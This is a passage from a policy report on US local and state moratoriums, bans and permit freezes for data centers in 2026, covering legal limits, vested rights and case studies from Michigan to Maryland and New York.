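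Nearly all moratoriums exempt projects that officials have already approved. Charlotte, North Carolina, lets data centers approved before June 8, 2026, go ahead, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Lima, Ohio, exempted a Google facility under construction. An older agreement can also exempt a site. In Genoa Township, Michigan, a development agreement already allows a 200,000-square-foot data center on one site, and lawyers advised that pausing it would violate state law, according to WHMI's *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Genoa Township*.

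Projects with a pending application are the hardest to classify. If the ordinance stops only approvals, a developer may be able to file during the pause and later claim the right to be reviewed under the old rules. An ordinance that also stops staff from accepting applications protects the town better.

### Length, extensions and replacement rules

A pause has to last long enough for officials to study the issue, draft rules, hold hearings and vote. Hillsboro, Oregon, allowed 120 days for all of this. It scheduled a planning commission hearing for August 26 and council readings for September 15 and October 6. The pause was due to end seven weeks later, on November 24. Utah limits these moratoriums to 180 days, but the minutes of the Logan Municipal Council (2026) indicate that a city may get more time if its new ordinance is already under review.

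Other places have needed longer. Cleveland started with three months and allowed for three more. Bloomington's council voted unanimously in November to extend its moratorium by two years, after two long hearings on draft rules. Young reports in *Reno extends moratorium on new data centers through August 2027* that Reno, Nevada, extended its pause until August 31, 2027, and that the council cannot lift it until new regulations are in the city code. Madison's 12-month pause, by contrast, ends as soon as the city adopts an ordinance.

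Replacement rules usually limit data centers to certain districts and set standards for noise, water and power. Wixom, Michigan, drafted rules that would also require minimum distances from homes, proof of utility capacity and a plan for decommissioning the site.

A council can also fail to replace its pause with lasting rules. Mason, Michigan, wrote an ordinance during its moratorium, but residents feared it would encourage data centers and petitioned for a referendum. The council repealed the ordinance in March. Mayor Russell Whipple said waiting for the vote would have left the city unable to act for about five months, according to WKAR's *East Lansing passes data center moratorium while evaluating zoning ordinances* (2026).

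### East Lansing, Michigan

The city council of East Lansing, Michigan, voted unanimously on March 17, 2026, for a six-month moratorium on data centers, before any developer had applied to build one. The reason given in the agenda item was that the zoning code did not adequately consider how data centers affect "the environment, public health and safety, community character and aesthetics", according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Council Delays Vote on Apartment, Places Moratorium on Data Centers*. City Attorney Steven Joppich said the code also left it unclear how staff should process an application.

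Councilmember Kerry Ebersole Singh voted for the pause but worried about losing tax revenue while the city faced a large deficit. Staff agreed to tell the council about any informal inquiries so that it could consider ending the pause early.

The city formed a workgroup with members from the planning and public works departments, the planning commission and the environment commission. The workgroup soon found little room for data centers in the city. Principal Planner Landon Bartley told the planning commission in May that there was "essentially nowhere" to build one, according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Weighs Data Center Rules Ahead of Moratorium Deadline*. Bartley hoped to bring recommendations to the council on July 21, which would have left almost two months before the moratorium expired.

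East Lansing staff presented a preliminary report in August and asked for more time to consult experts. The council extended the pause by six months, to March 17, 2027. Mayor Erik Altmann said the city would avoid the backlash in nearby communities by proposing stricter zoning from the start, according to *East Lansing extends data center moratorium as it plans zoning changes* (Roth, 2026). Two Michigan State professors later reviewed the draft language and suggested treating data centers differently depending on their size, according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Plans ‘Data Week’ Ahead of Proposed Data Center Regulations*.

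Staff presented the proposed rules to residents on October 22. The main ones appear in East Lansing Info's *New Data Center Regulations Previewed at Community Meeting*:

- Data centers could open only in the two industrial zones and would need a special-use permit.
- The largest category would have to stay under 500,000 square feet, the middle one under 250,000 and the smallest under 10,000.
- Evaporative cooling would be illegal.
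- Noise at the property line could not exceed 55 dBA by day and 45 dBA at night, with separate low-frequency limits of 65 and 55 dBC.
- Operators would pay for noise studies before construction, after construction and every year after that, by a firm the city chooses.
- Developers would have to post bonds to cover the cost of decommissioning.

The zoning map would restrict data centers more than the size limits would. The two industrial zones contain only eight parcels, totaling 15 to 20 acres. The average parcel is therefore about two acres, or roughly 90,000 square feet, much too small for a single-story building of 250,000 square feet. A larger project would need a rezoning, which the council could refuse.

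The noise limits are also strict. Even at 1,000 feet, the ten cooling-tower fans in the earlier example produce about 55 dBA, which is 10 dB above the night limit. At Great Oak, Virginia, average readings exceeded the proposed nighttime limit on low-frequency noise even after Amazon's data centers got new fans.

By late October, the city had received "quite a few inquiries" but no formal application. Staff could have introduced an ordinance on November 17 at the earliest, but Bartley expected the process to continue into late December or early 2027. The planning commission and the council must both hold hearings before a final vote, which could leave little time before the March deadline.

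### Legal limits

Vested rights are the most common obstacle to applying a moratorium to a project already under way. In Chatham County, North Carolina, Eco TIP had spent $11 million on a proposed 750 MW site for cryptocurrency mining when the county adopted a one-year moratorium in February. Eco TIP's *Complaint* (2026) argued that state law exempted the project and that the county had refused to recognize the exemption. North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the company also invoked "permit choice", a state rule that generally lets applicants keep the rules in force when they applied. A state judge exempted the company from the moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*.

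Nashville has done better in court so far. DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, applied for a building permit next to the Nashville Zoo before the city changed its rules, so, according to WPLN News (2026), a recently amended Tennessee law may protect the project. On July 21, the council unanimously paused all data center permits until December 1 and passed strict permanent regulations, Nashville Scene reported.

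DC BLOX sued on August 11, arguing that the city had violated its right to equal protection, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). The complaint cited comments by the mayor and a council member as evidence of a "targeted attack" on one company, the Nashville Banner reported. A federal judge dismissed most of the suit in October, according to Akers' *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that one reason was the company's inconsistency about what kind of property interest it was claiming. Because the dismissal was without prejudice, the company can sue again and the ruling is only a limited precedent for other cities.

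Exclusionary-zoning rules matter more for permanent bans than for moratoriums. Michigan's zoning law generally forbids a local government to exclude a land use entirely if the area has a demonstrated need for it and a suitable place to put it. When a Kalamazoo commissioner suggested an outright ban, City Attorney Aaron Leal said it would violate this law (McNeill, 2026, *Kalamazoo city commission sends data center moratorium to planning commission*). The city instead adopted a pause and aimed to rewrite its zoning within about a year. East Lansing's proposal to allow data centers in two small zones is easier to defend than a total ban, but a developer could still argue that the zones are too small to be useful.

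A developer may also claim that a moratorium is a taking. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and a regulation can be a taking if it goes too far. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners sought compensation for two moratoriums that had stopped building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that a temporary ban on all development is not automatically a taking. Courts must instead weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The Court added that moratoriums of more than a year deserve special skepticism.

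This test usually favors local governments. Suppose a developer owns land worth $80 million and pays 8% a year to finance it. A 12-month pause costs $6.4 million in interest, but the land keeps most of its value and the owner can still use it for something else. Courts seldom treat a loss of that size as a taking. A longer pause is riskier for the government, and the three-year moratorium in Huron County, Michigan, would last longer than the ones at Lake Tahoe.

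The Hill County lawsuit shows how developers try to make a stronger claim. The company had contracts to buy more than 800 acres and argued that the moratorium had made these purchase rights worthless, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). It sought $100 million, and the county dropped its moratorium before any court had ruled on the claim. The threat of damages this large may deter a small county even if the claim would probably fail.

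Developers may also be able to bring takings claims early. In a case that did not involve a data center, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee let a landowner's claim proceed after Nashville refused to process a building permit in the normal way, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*.

State pre-emption can make all these questions irrelevant, because a local moratorium that conflicts with a state law like West Virginia's is invalid no matter how good its findings are.

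### Permanent bans in Monterey Park and Woodford County

How hard a permanent ban is to repeal depends on who adopted it. Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, first adopted a moratorium after residents objected to a data center proposed at 1977 Saturn Avenue. The council then banned data centers by ordinance and put a ban on the June 2 ballot as Measure NDC. CBS News reported that the developer withdrew its application and did not contest the measure.

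Voters approved the measure by 10,321 to 1,362, or 88.34%, according to county results in Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers*. Some reports give 86%, which comes from the incomplete count on the day after the election. Governing noted that only another public vote can reverse the ban, so a future council could not lift it in exchange for tax revenue.

Monterey Park's measure changed the city's land use plan and defines data centers to include a "dedicated space within a building" that houses a large group of networked computers, according to the city's *Notice of Election* (2026). This definition is broader than those in Madison and Cleveland, which exclude data centers that serve another main use on the same property.

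Woodford County, Kentucky, adopted its ban without a referendum. The fiscal court, the county's elected governing body, voted unanimously in September to prohibit data center construction and to restrict landfills and large battery storage. Urbano described the ban as the state's first permanent county ban. A later fiscal court could normally repeal it by an ordinary vote, so it is less durable than Monterey Park's.

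### Arguments for and against a pause

The best argument for a moratorium is that without one, developers can secure the right to build under the old rules while officials are still writing new ones. Trini Pehlivanoglu, a council member in Lansing, Michigan, explained her support for the city's six-month moratorium by saying, "I prefer to not build the plane while I'm flying it" (1320 WILS, *Lansing City Council Approves Data Center Moratorium*). The AI Now Institute, which favors moratoriums, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to learn about the issue and take part.

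Critics reply that officials can write rules without stopping applications. Melissa Birchard calls moratoriums a "blunt policy instrument" in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. The center suggests that transparency, consultation and measures to reduce emissions could address residents' concerns before a moratorium is needed. This is good advice for a town that no developer has approached, but it is less useful where a developer could apply soon, because applications can still be filed during a consultation.

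A more serious objection is that moratoriums create uncertainty for developers. A developer who waits out a pause may face an extension, as in Bloomington, or a ban, as in Groton, Connecticut. Jason Brown of UA Local 333, a pipefitters' union, told the Lansing council that a moratorium felt "like you're just unwilling to hear any new ideas", according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). Supporters can answer that outdated rules also create uncertainty, as Joppich's comments in East Lansing suggest. A fixed timetable like Hillsboro's addresses the objection better than open-ended extensions.

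If the developer waits out a one-year pause, the town loses about one year of tax revenue, or $27.8 million for Georgia's representative campus. The town loses all the revenue if the developer leaves. The expected loss is much smaller in a place like East Lansing, which has no formal application and little land for a large campus.

A local moratorium may move a project only a short distance. Some Lansing residents worried that a pause would send projects to other cities, and the AI Now Institute concedes that local moratoriums can push data centers into neighboring areas with weaker rules. It cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affects the same air. Manatee County, Florida, adopted a pause after neighboring DeSoto County approved a controversial data center. Advocates therefore want statewide or national moratoriums, though a statewide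 pause can also send projects to the next state. A local pause can still keep noise and heavy water use away from a town if the project moves far enough, but it does little about regional electricity prices.

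## Local pauses in North Carolina, Kentucky, Arkansas, Colorado and Maryland

Few of the local moratoriums adopted in North Carolina, Kentucky, Arkansas and Colorado in 2026 appear to have stopped an existing proposal. In many places nobody had applied to build a data center, and in others the project that had alarmed residents was exempt. In Maryland, however, Montgomery County halted a 360 MW campus planned at a former coal plant, and Prince George's and Harford counties acted against two other large proposals.

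### North Carolina

More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have paused new data centers since February, according to Carolina Journal, which is published by the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank. Chatham County, Gates County and the town of Canton were among the first. Axios (2026) reported that all three adopted 12-month moratoriums that also cover cryptocurrency mining. By early September, 14 counties and 20 municipalities had moratoriums, up from 11 and 17 a month earlier, according to a North State Journal count cited by the blog TradesmenUp.

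The table shows how much the pauses differ.

| Place | Adopted in 2026 | First term | Vote, scope or later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates County and Canton | By late February | 12 months | Also cover cryptocurrency mining |
| Apex | Spring | 12 months | Ends in April 2027 |
| Charlotte | June 8 | 150 days | Unanimous; extended to October 2027 |
| Davie County | Early July | 1 year | Unanimous |
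| Greensboro | August 18 | 180 days | 8–0; covers projects above 10 MW |
| Durham County | August | 9 months | Covers large data centers |
| Statesville | Mid-September | 180 days | Unanimous; spares a project under way |

Officials in several of these communities told Carolina Public Press that their planning ordinances were too old to deal with modern data centers. In Davie County, the concern was size, and Commissioner Mark Jones spoke of a 600-acre industrial campus in one of the state's smallest counties, according to WFAE's *Davie County passes one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Greensboro's staff had proposed a 120-day pause, but the council wanted a longer one.

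State law regulates these pauses in some detail. Section 160D-107 of the North Carolina General Statutes sets no maximum length, but a moratorium may last only as long as officials reasonably need to resolve the problem. Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, the governing board must hold a public hearing before it votes. The ordinance itself must:

- describe the problem and explain why the alternatives to a moratorium were inadequate
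- list the approvals it suspends and explain how suspending them will help
- give an end date and justify the length
- set a schedule for the work officials will do during the pause.

A board can extend a moratorium only if it has taken the steps it promised and new facts justify more time. If a developer sues, the court must schedule an expedited hearing, and the local government has to prove that it followed the procedures.

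The statute also protects many projects already under way. Unless there is an imminent threat, a moratorium does not apply if the project has a valid building permit, officials have accepted its special use permit application as complete, or the developer has spent substantial sums relying on an earlier approval. Eco TIP based its lawsuit against Chatham County on this law (Dixon, 2026, *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium*) and won an exemption. Statesville's pause also does not affect a Compass data center near Interstate 40, according to Urbano.

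Following the required schedule for its moratorium, Charlotte set aside the first 75 days to study data centers and other cities' rules, and the last 75 to propose changes to its code. This was not enough time, so after a hearing on October 12, the council voted on October 26 to extend the pause until October 18, 2027, at the latest, according to the City of Charlotte. The whole pause could last about 16 months. The city plans to hire a consultant to draft detailed requirements, and a community task force will continue its work.

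Sanford and Lee County decided against a moratorium, warning in a public notice that one would create a "legal quagmire", and updated their development rules instead, according to Public Radio East's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026). Raleigh and the counties of Johnston, Person and Franklin also had no moratorium in late August. Wendell's pause expires at the end of December 2026, an early test of whether North Carolina towns can finish new rules on time.

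Another state law makes it harder for a pause in North Carolina to lead to a ban. A 2024 hurricane relief bill restricted "downzoning", or rezoning a property so that its owner can do less with it. Axios reported that many municipalities believe this restriction prevents them from rezoning land to exclude data centers. They can more easily use a moratorium to write standards for noise, water and siting, although strict standards could also lead to a dispute over the law.

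The largest project that a moratorium could affect may be Project Delta, an 1,848-acre AI campus that a developer plans in Stokes County. The county planning board voted 6 to 1 on July 9 to recommend a six-month moratorium. The Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026), a legal advocacy group, expected the moratorium, if adopted, to affect Project Delta. Under the moratorium statute, whether it did would depend largely on how far the developer's applications had progressed by then.

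Opponents argue that the moratoriums discourage investment well beyond the projects they delay. "Capital flows where it is wanted and stays where it's welcome," Gary Salamido of the North Carolina Chamber told Carolina Journal. Two Republican legislators, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, agreed that residents deserve answers about energy and water but warned that the jobs and tax revenue would go to Virginia or Georgia. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation doubts that local moratoriums will have much practical effect, because few places have enough power, transmission lines, water and land for a large data center. If he is right, many of the pauses do little to hinder the industry or protect residents.

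The legislature has left most decisions to local governments. A House bill for a two-year statewide moratorium on data centers of 100 MW or more did not get past the Rules Committee. The House passed a separate bill on utility contracts, sound assessments and water standards, but it has been stuck in a Senate committee since June 8. Legislators repealed the sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity, and the repeal should raise $21.4 million in the 2026–27 fiscal year.

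### Kentucky

Kentucky has more than two dozen operating data centers and many more proposed, according to the state's association of counties. Residents' activism led rural Bell County to pass a two-year moratorium, WUKY's *Rural Kentucky county passes two-year data center moratorium* (2026) reported on August 12. Allen County also paused development for two years, and its leaders said the county could become a site for future projects, according to WNKY's *Allen County pauses data center development for two years*. London's city council voted 5 to 1 for a moratorium through September 30, 2028. The city's planning commission can extend it by up to a year, LEX 18 reported, so the pause could last about three years.

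Daviess County, Kentucky, adopted a shorter, 12-month pause on May 28, after news broke of a hyperscale project at an idled aluminum mill in neighboring Hancock County. Charlie Castlen, Daviess County's top elected official, had never heard the word "hyperscale" before, according to *Some Kentucky counties and cities are hitting pause on data centers* (Niemeyer, 2026). The moratorium gives Daviess County time to write its own rules but cannot stop the project in Hancock County.

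Bullitt County paused new projects for a year because its water and power systems were already under strain. Its top official told WDRB there was "no appetite" for a data center in the county. Edmonson County's one-year moratorium covers data centers, AI facilities, cryptocurrency mines and other "high-intensity computing", according to WNKY's *Edmonson County enacts one-year moratorium on Data Centers, AI Facilities*. Lexington's council voted unanimously on June 9 to pause rezoning requests and development plans for data centers, according to WEKU's *Lexington enacts moratorium on data center development* (2026).

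The two-year terms may be longer than Kentucky's planning law allows. Chapter 100 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes lets a local government adopt interim land use regulations for up to 12 months while its planning commission completes a comprehensive plan. A moratorium that relied only on this provision would lose its legal basis after the first year.

Counties can try to rely on broader powers. The draft moratorium ordinance in the Calloway County Fiscal Court's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026) cites KRS 67.083, which gives counties general authority, including over public health and safety, and sets no time limit on a moratorium. But the statute also requires counties to follow chapter 100 when they plan and zone, so a developer could argue that a county cannot use its general powers to avoid the 12-month limit.

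A local government with a permanent zoning ordinance can also amend it to suspend data centers as a permitted use, after its planning commission holds a hearing. Such an amendment does not expire after 12 months. The legality of a two-year pause therefore depends on how officials adopted it, and a two-year pause is easier to challenge than a one-year pause. A developer with no project in Bell or Allen County would have little reason to pay for a lawsuit.

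In Oldham County, Kentucky, the governing body voted 4 to 2 for a 150-day pause. An earlier draft would have exempted a pending application, but members removed the exemption before the vote, according to Forward Kentucky's *Oldham County passes sweeping data center moratorium*. The pause therefore applied to that developer too.

Mercer County, Kentucky, adopted a one-year moratorium on August 11, after months of debate over whether to welcome a hyperscale data center. The moratorium does not apply inside a small city that is considering a huge project, according to Niemeyer (2026), *A county's data center moratorium doesn't include a small city*. The county's planning commission had already recommended an ordinance on July 30, after hearing an earlier draft in April (Mercer County, *Planning & Zoning*), so the county may need less than a year to replace the pause with permanent rules.

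### Arkansas

The longest moratorium in Arkansas is in Independence County, where no developer had proposed a data center. On August 10, the quorum court, the county's legislature, voted unanimously for a five-year pause. Members worried about water and power and doubted that a data center would bring many jobs.

A dispute over wind turbines also influenced the vote, according to the Arkansas Advocate's *Outside of Little Rock, Arkansas counties and cities move ahead* (2026). In October 2025, the county had banned turbines for three years, then learned that a company had dozens of contracts that predated the ban. Brad Covington, a Republican member of the quorum court, said no rule required companies to come before local authorities. "They can just, willy nilly, sell land and build data centers", he told the Advocate. This is a good argument for acting early but a weaker one for a five-year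 pause, since the county could probably write a permit requirement in a few months.

Madison County followed in mid-August with a unanimous vote for a three-year moratorium, also without a known project, according to Platt (2026), in *MAP*. Union and Carroll counties had each adopted a one-year pause in June, and the city of Russellville a six-month pause in July. By August 24, five Arkansas counties had moratoriums, and all five had Republican majorities on their quorum courts.

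Pulaski County, which includes Little Rock, has had the most prominent dispute but no moratorium. Residents object to two large projects in the area. On May 26, the quorum court appeared to pass a one-year pause after narrowly voting to exempt one of the two, a Connecticut-based company's project (Vrbin, 2026, *Arkansas’ most populous county approves data center moratorium, but with exemption*). The county clerk then found a counting error. The measure had received eight votes but needed ten, two thirds of the 15 members (Vrbin, 2026, *Data center moratorium in Arkansas’ most populous county didn’t pass, review finds*). Later attempts in Pulaski County and Little Rock also failed.

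The larger cities have mostly passed regulations instead of moratoriums. Little Rock and Fayetteville did so in June. In August, Fayetteville added a requirement that data centers use batteries instead of generators as their main backup power. Operators there also need an amended city permit to expand. In September, North Little Rock limited data center campuses to one type of industrial zone and required developers to prove that they would not strain local utilities, Urbano reported. Unlike the rural moratoriums, these rules have no end date and apply in places where developers want to build.

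Arkansas had six large proposed data centers in August, including two under construction. One project, in Miller County, has received little attention. The Dallas company Bentaus has acquired more than 2,700 acres there for the data center, which was announced in February.

### Colorado

Denver has about 50 of Colorado's roughly 60 data centers. Its city council voted unanimously on May 18 for a one-year moratorium, which expires on May 21, 2027. A dispute over a CoreSite data center in the Globeville and Elyria-Swansea neighborhood prompted the moratorium, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The moratorium does not apply to construction the city had already permitted, so CoreSite can continue building. *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development* (Wilson, 2026) lists most of the measures in the table.

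| Place | Adopted or extended | Length | Scope or history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larimer County | January 27, extended twice | To February 2027 | First pause lasted 30 days |
| Denver | May 18 | 1 year | Exempts permitted construction |
| Jefferson County | Extended May 19 | To March 2027 | Exempts projects under way |
| Boulder County | Early June | 6 months | Due to end in early December |
| Broomfield | July | 18 months | Data centers of 10 MW or more |
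| Lochbuie | July | 5 years | Longest in the state |
| Woodland Park | By early August | 18 months | Council wanted to spare ordinary server rooms |
| Monument | By early August | 6 months | City in a conservative county |

Local officials in Colorado say they acted partly because the state legislature did not. Two competing bills failed in the last days of the session. One would have required data centers with peak demand above 30 MW to seek renewable energy, and the other would have given the industry a sales tax exemption. Denver council member Diana Romero Campbell was glad the city was not waiting for the state to decide.

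Outdated zoning codes were another reason. Jefferson County's commissioners noted that the closest thing to a definition of a data center in their code was almost 50 years old. Larimer County wanted to study power use, noise, heat and suitable locations before writing its standards. Its pause has taken three resolutions so far, for 30 days, six months and another six months. In Lochbuie, a small town northeast of Denver, Mayor Jamie Jeffery presented the town's five-year pause as a precedent for the rest of Colorado.

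Denver is using its moratorium to set up a working group of residents, utilities, unions, advocates and industry representatives. City leaders announced on August 18 that they would start recruiting members that week. The group is due to make recommendations by May, before the moratorium ends, but the council will not take up a policy package until the summer, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026). On that timetable, Denver will need to extend the moratorium to avoid a gap before its new rules take effect.

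Some Colorado governments limited data centers without a moratorium. Longmont capped their energy use at 5% of the region's grid, or 100 MW. Weld County allows data centers under 50 MW in unincorporated industrial areas. It has issued repeated stop-work orders against the company Global AI for unauthorized construction near Windsor, where a proposed data center could become the state's largest. Aurora rejected a moratorium in August but is writing stricter operating standards.

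Other places are still competing for data centers. Douglas County approved a $19 million tax rebate in August for one under construction in Parker. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition warned that the industry will see a community with a moratorium as "closed for business" and said local leaders should work with companies on reasonable rules instead.

Logan County, in the northeastern plains, has already done roughly what Diorio recommends, though it paused projects first. It adopted a 180-day moratorium in October 2025 and replaced it with regulations in February 2026, according to Bommarito's *Colorado Moratoria*. The short pause evidently did not drive away one developer. Big Pivots' *What triggered Denver's moratorium?* (2026) reported that county officials then expected a proposal for a data center worth as much as $15 billion on land now used mainly to grow winter wheat.

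### Montgomery County, Maryland, and the Dickerson campus

Atmosphere Data Centers, a California company, wants to build five data centers at a former coal plant in Dickerson, on the Potomac River northwest of Washington. The campus would use 360 MW, according to Nature Forward, an environmental group that opposes the project. About 288,000 households use that much power. The coal plant closed in 2020, and Terra Energy later bought the site.

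The project already had a conditional use approval, which a county hearing examiner granted to Terra Energy in November 2024 for data centers and battery storage. The county code did not define data centers, so the examiner treated one as a "cable communications system", a category written for cable television and similar networks. Atmosphere took over the data center plans and applied in 2026 to amend the approval.

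The company's case for the site is stronger than most. Atmosphere DC Dickerson Property Owner's *Petitioner's Statement in Support of Application and Statement of Operations* (2026) places the campus on about 110 acres zoned for heavy industry, surrounded by forest and roughly 2,400 to 2,500 feet from the nearest home. Transmission lines cross the property. Atmosphere expects about 250 employees and says it would pay for the electrical equipment, including a substation costing more than $70 million. It also argues that a data center would affect the area much less than the coal plant did.

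Residents' main worry is water. *'Another piece of the puzzle'* (Barnes, 2026) quotes Steven Findlay of the Sugarloaf Citizens Association, who told Montgomery Community Media, "This thing is right on the Potomac River." Atmosphere's filing lists an average withdrawal of 69,300 gallons a day, about what 500 homes use indoors, and a maximum of 500,000, but Nature Forward points to a 2025 permit application for up to 2 million gallons on peak days. The state permit would set the legal maximum, so the daily average is a poor guide to how much the campus could take from the river during a drought.

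Atmosphere also cites a nearby trash incinerator and power equipment as evidence that a data center would fit in, but Nature Forward argues that the area, which includes the incinerator and a gas power plant, already has too many sources of pollution to add another.

County officials tried three measures in quick succession. On June 12, County Executive Marc Elrich ordered the permitting department to stop processing data center permits for six months. The order covered projects already proposed, including Dickerson, according to Fox 5 DC's *Montgomery County pausing data center permits for 6 months*. But four days later, MoCo Monitor's *Council Hearing Set on Two-Year Data Center Permit Moratorium* (2026) described a two-year bill by council member Will Jawando as the only moratorium proposal that would cover Dickerson, so the order's effect on the campus was unclear at the time. Atmosphere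 appealed to the county's zoning hearings office in July, arguing that Elrich had exceeded his authority.

Council leaders wanted a firmer legal basis. In their July 15 memo, *Data Center Legislation*, Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles (2026) proposed passing a moratorium as a law and prohibiting hyperscale data centers in every zone in the county. They called the zoning change a "bridge" to more detailed rules.

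The council's economic development committee advanced an 18-month moratorium on July 22. This was a compromise between Jawando's two years and the six months Evan Glass had proposed, according to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet. The full council approved it 11–0 on July 28, as Montgomery Community Media's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months* reported. The pause runs until early 2028 and replaces Elrich's order. The council also unanimously passed the zoning prohibition, which took effect on August 17.

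Both measures apply to a building or group of buildings with an electricity demand of at least 25 MW. Food & Water Watch complained in *Montgomery County, MD Unanimously Passes 18-Month Moratorium on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) that smaller data centers are not covered. Atmosphere's project is covered. Its five buildings would average 72 MW each, and the definition counts their combined demand, so the company cannot avoid the rules by building one at a time.

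The 2024 approval probably does not protect the project either. Maryland courts generally recognize a vested right only when an owner has a valid permit and has visibly begun construction. The approval was an early step, and the owner still had to record the property's plats before getting any building permit, according to the Montgomery County Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings' *Hearing Examiner's Report and Decision*. Atmosphere could still argue that the county unfairly changed its interpretation of the cable category, as the company did in its appeal of Elrich's order. But Council President Natali Fani-González told The Banner that the company "can't appeal" the council's moratorium.

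The zoning prohibition is the more serious obstacle for Atmosphere because it has no end date. After the moratorium expires in 2028, the company still cannot build unless the council has changed the zoning again. An attorney for Atmosphere warned the previous winter that a moratorium would "quite possibly derail" the project. The county scheduled a hearing on the five-building plan for November 12 and 13, but a favorable decision would not override the prohibition.

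Atmosphere may also face a state review. In September, Governor Wes Moore created a task force to assess proposed data centers of 25 MW or more against five state priorities, including covering their own costs and giving communities a voice. Environmental groups consider the order too vague and want a statewide pause. Barnes reported that local leaders expect to use the state's findings but make their own decisions.

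### Other Maryland counties

In Prince George's County, the dispute began with a plan to turn the closed Landover Mall into a hyperscale data center. Protests led the county to form a task force, which recommended community benefit agreements and zoning that keeps data centers away from homes (Spotlight PA, 2026). In July 2026, the county followed a six-month pause in 2025 with a two-year pause on hyperscale data centers (WTOP News, *Prince George's Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development*, 2026). The protest campaign blocked a $5 billion project that could have covered more than 80 acres (Abamu, *An unexpected activist emerged to help block a $5 billion data center*, 2026). One of its leaders, Taylor Frazier McCollum, had lived less than a mile from the site.

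Harford County, northeast of Baltimore, adopted Maryland's only permanent county ban. The owner of a golf course had proposed a hyperscale campus there, and two residents, Bryan Cornell and Krissy Flatau, organized the opposition. Cornell's 17-acre property borders the course (Bansil, 2026, *How 2 political outsiders led the push*). Baltimore County instead extended its moratorium by one year on September 22 (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*).

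Anne Arundel County's council considered an outright ban but voted unanimously on September 21 for a 15-month moratorium. The moratorium exempts expansions of existing facilities, such as the Sandy Farms Data Center near Baltimore's main airport (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*). Seven weeks after the vote, the developer of Sandy Farms was planning to nearly double the center's 109,455 square feet (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel data center slated to nearly double in size*). Exempting expansions avoids punishing existing businesses, but without a size limit it can allow almost as much construction as a new data center would need.

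### Pausing before an application or after one

The pauses in Independence, Madison and Daviess counties were preventive, since no developer had proposed a data center in any of them. The table lists ten cases elsewhere that involved a known project, and how the local measure affected each project.

| Known project | Local measure | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Dickerson campus | Montgomery County: 18-month pause and zoning prohibition | Halted |
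| Landover Mall | Prince George's County: two-year pause | Halted |
| Golf-course campus | Harford County: permanent ban | Forbidden |
| Pending application in Oldham County | 150-day pause | Delayed |
| Sandy Farms expansion | Anne Arundel County: 15-month pause | Exempt |
| CoreSite | Denver: one-year pause | Exempt |
| Compass | Statesville: 180-day pause | Exempt |
| Eco TIP | Chatham County: one-year pause | Exempted by a judge |
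| Hyperscale proposal in a small city | Mercer County: one-year pause | Outside the area covered |
| Two projects near Little Rock | Pulaski County: proposed one-year pause | No pause adopted |

Only four of the ten measures bound a developer, and three of those were in Maryland. State law is probably part of the reason. A Maryland county can usually change its rules until construction has visibly begun, so Montgomery County could act even after its hearing examiner had approved a data center at Dickerson. In North Carolina, a developer may be protected from rule changes once officials accept a complete application for a special use permit, so a county that waits for a proposal before adopting a moratorium may be unable to apply it to that project.

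Preventive pauses avoid this problem because no developer has gained any rights yet. Their effect is hard to measure because there are no canceled projects to count. Some developers may choose another county without saying so, and places without enough power or water may not have attracted any developers anyway. A preventive pause is most useful where a site is attractive to developers and officials finish their new rules before the pause ends, as Logan County did before its expected $15 billion proposal.

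## State permit freezes in New York and Oregon

The governors of New York and Oregon have largely paused new large data centers without a moratorium law. Each ordered environmental officials to stop processing permits that a large data center usually needs. New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued her order on July 14, 2026, for data centers of 50 MW or more. Oregon Governor Tina Kotek issued hers on October 9. Local governments in both states can still approve a data center, but a developer normally cannot build one without an air permit for its generators.

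### Which projects New York has frozen

Hochul's Executive Order 62 requires the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues the state's air, water and wetlands permits, to hold certain applications without granting or refusing them. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the freeze covers data center construction and expansion applications that DEC had not declared complete before the order, along with any filed later. It affects only discretionary permits, which require officials to use their judgment.

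The threshold covers facilities that "consume or can consume" 50 MW, so a site built for 60 MW counts even if it averages 45 MW. The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as well as Empire AI, the state's AI research consortium.

Developers cannot easily avoid the freeze by leaving the words "data center" out of an application, because DEC may require an applicant to state in writing whether a project relates to a data center before declaring the application complete (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). Kosek and Lee find nothing in the order that stops permit renewals for projects under construction, but they advise developers to confirm this with DEC, which could read the order more broadly.

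The order does not affect local approvals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) therefore rejects the term "statewide data center moratorium" and notes that a project needing only local permits may be able to proceed. Few projects of this size are likely to qualify, because backup generators alone usually require an air permit.

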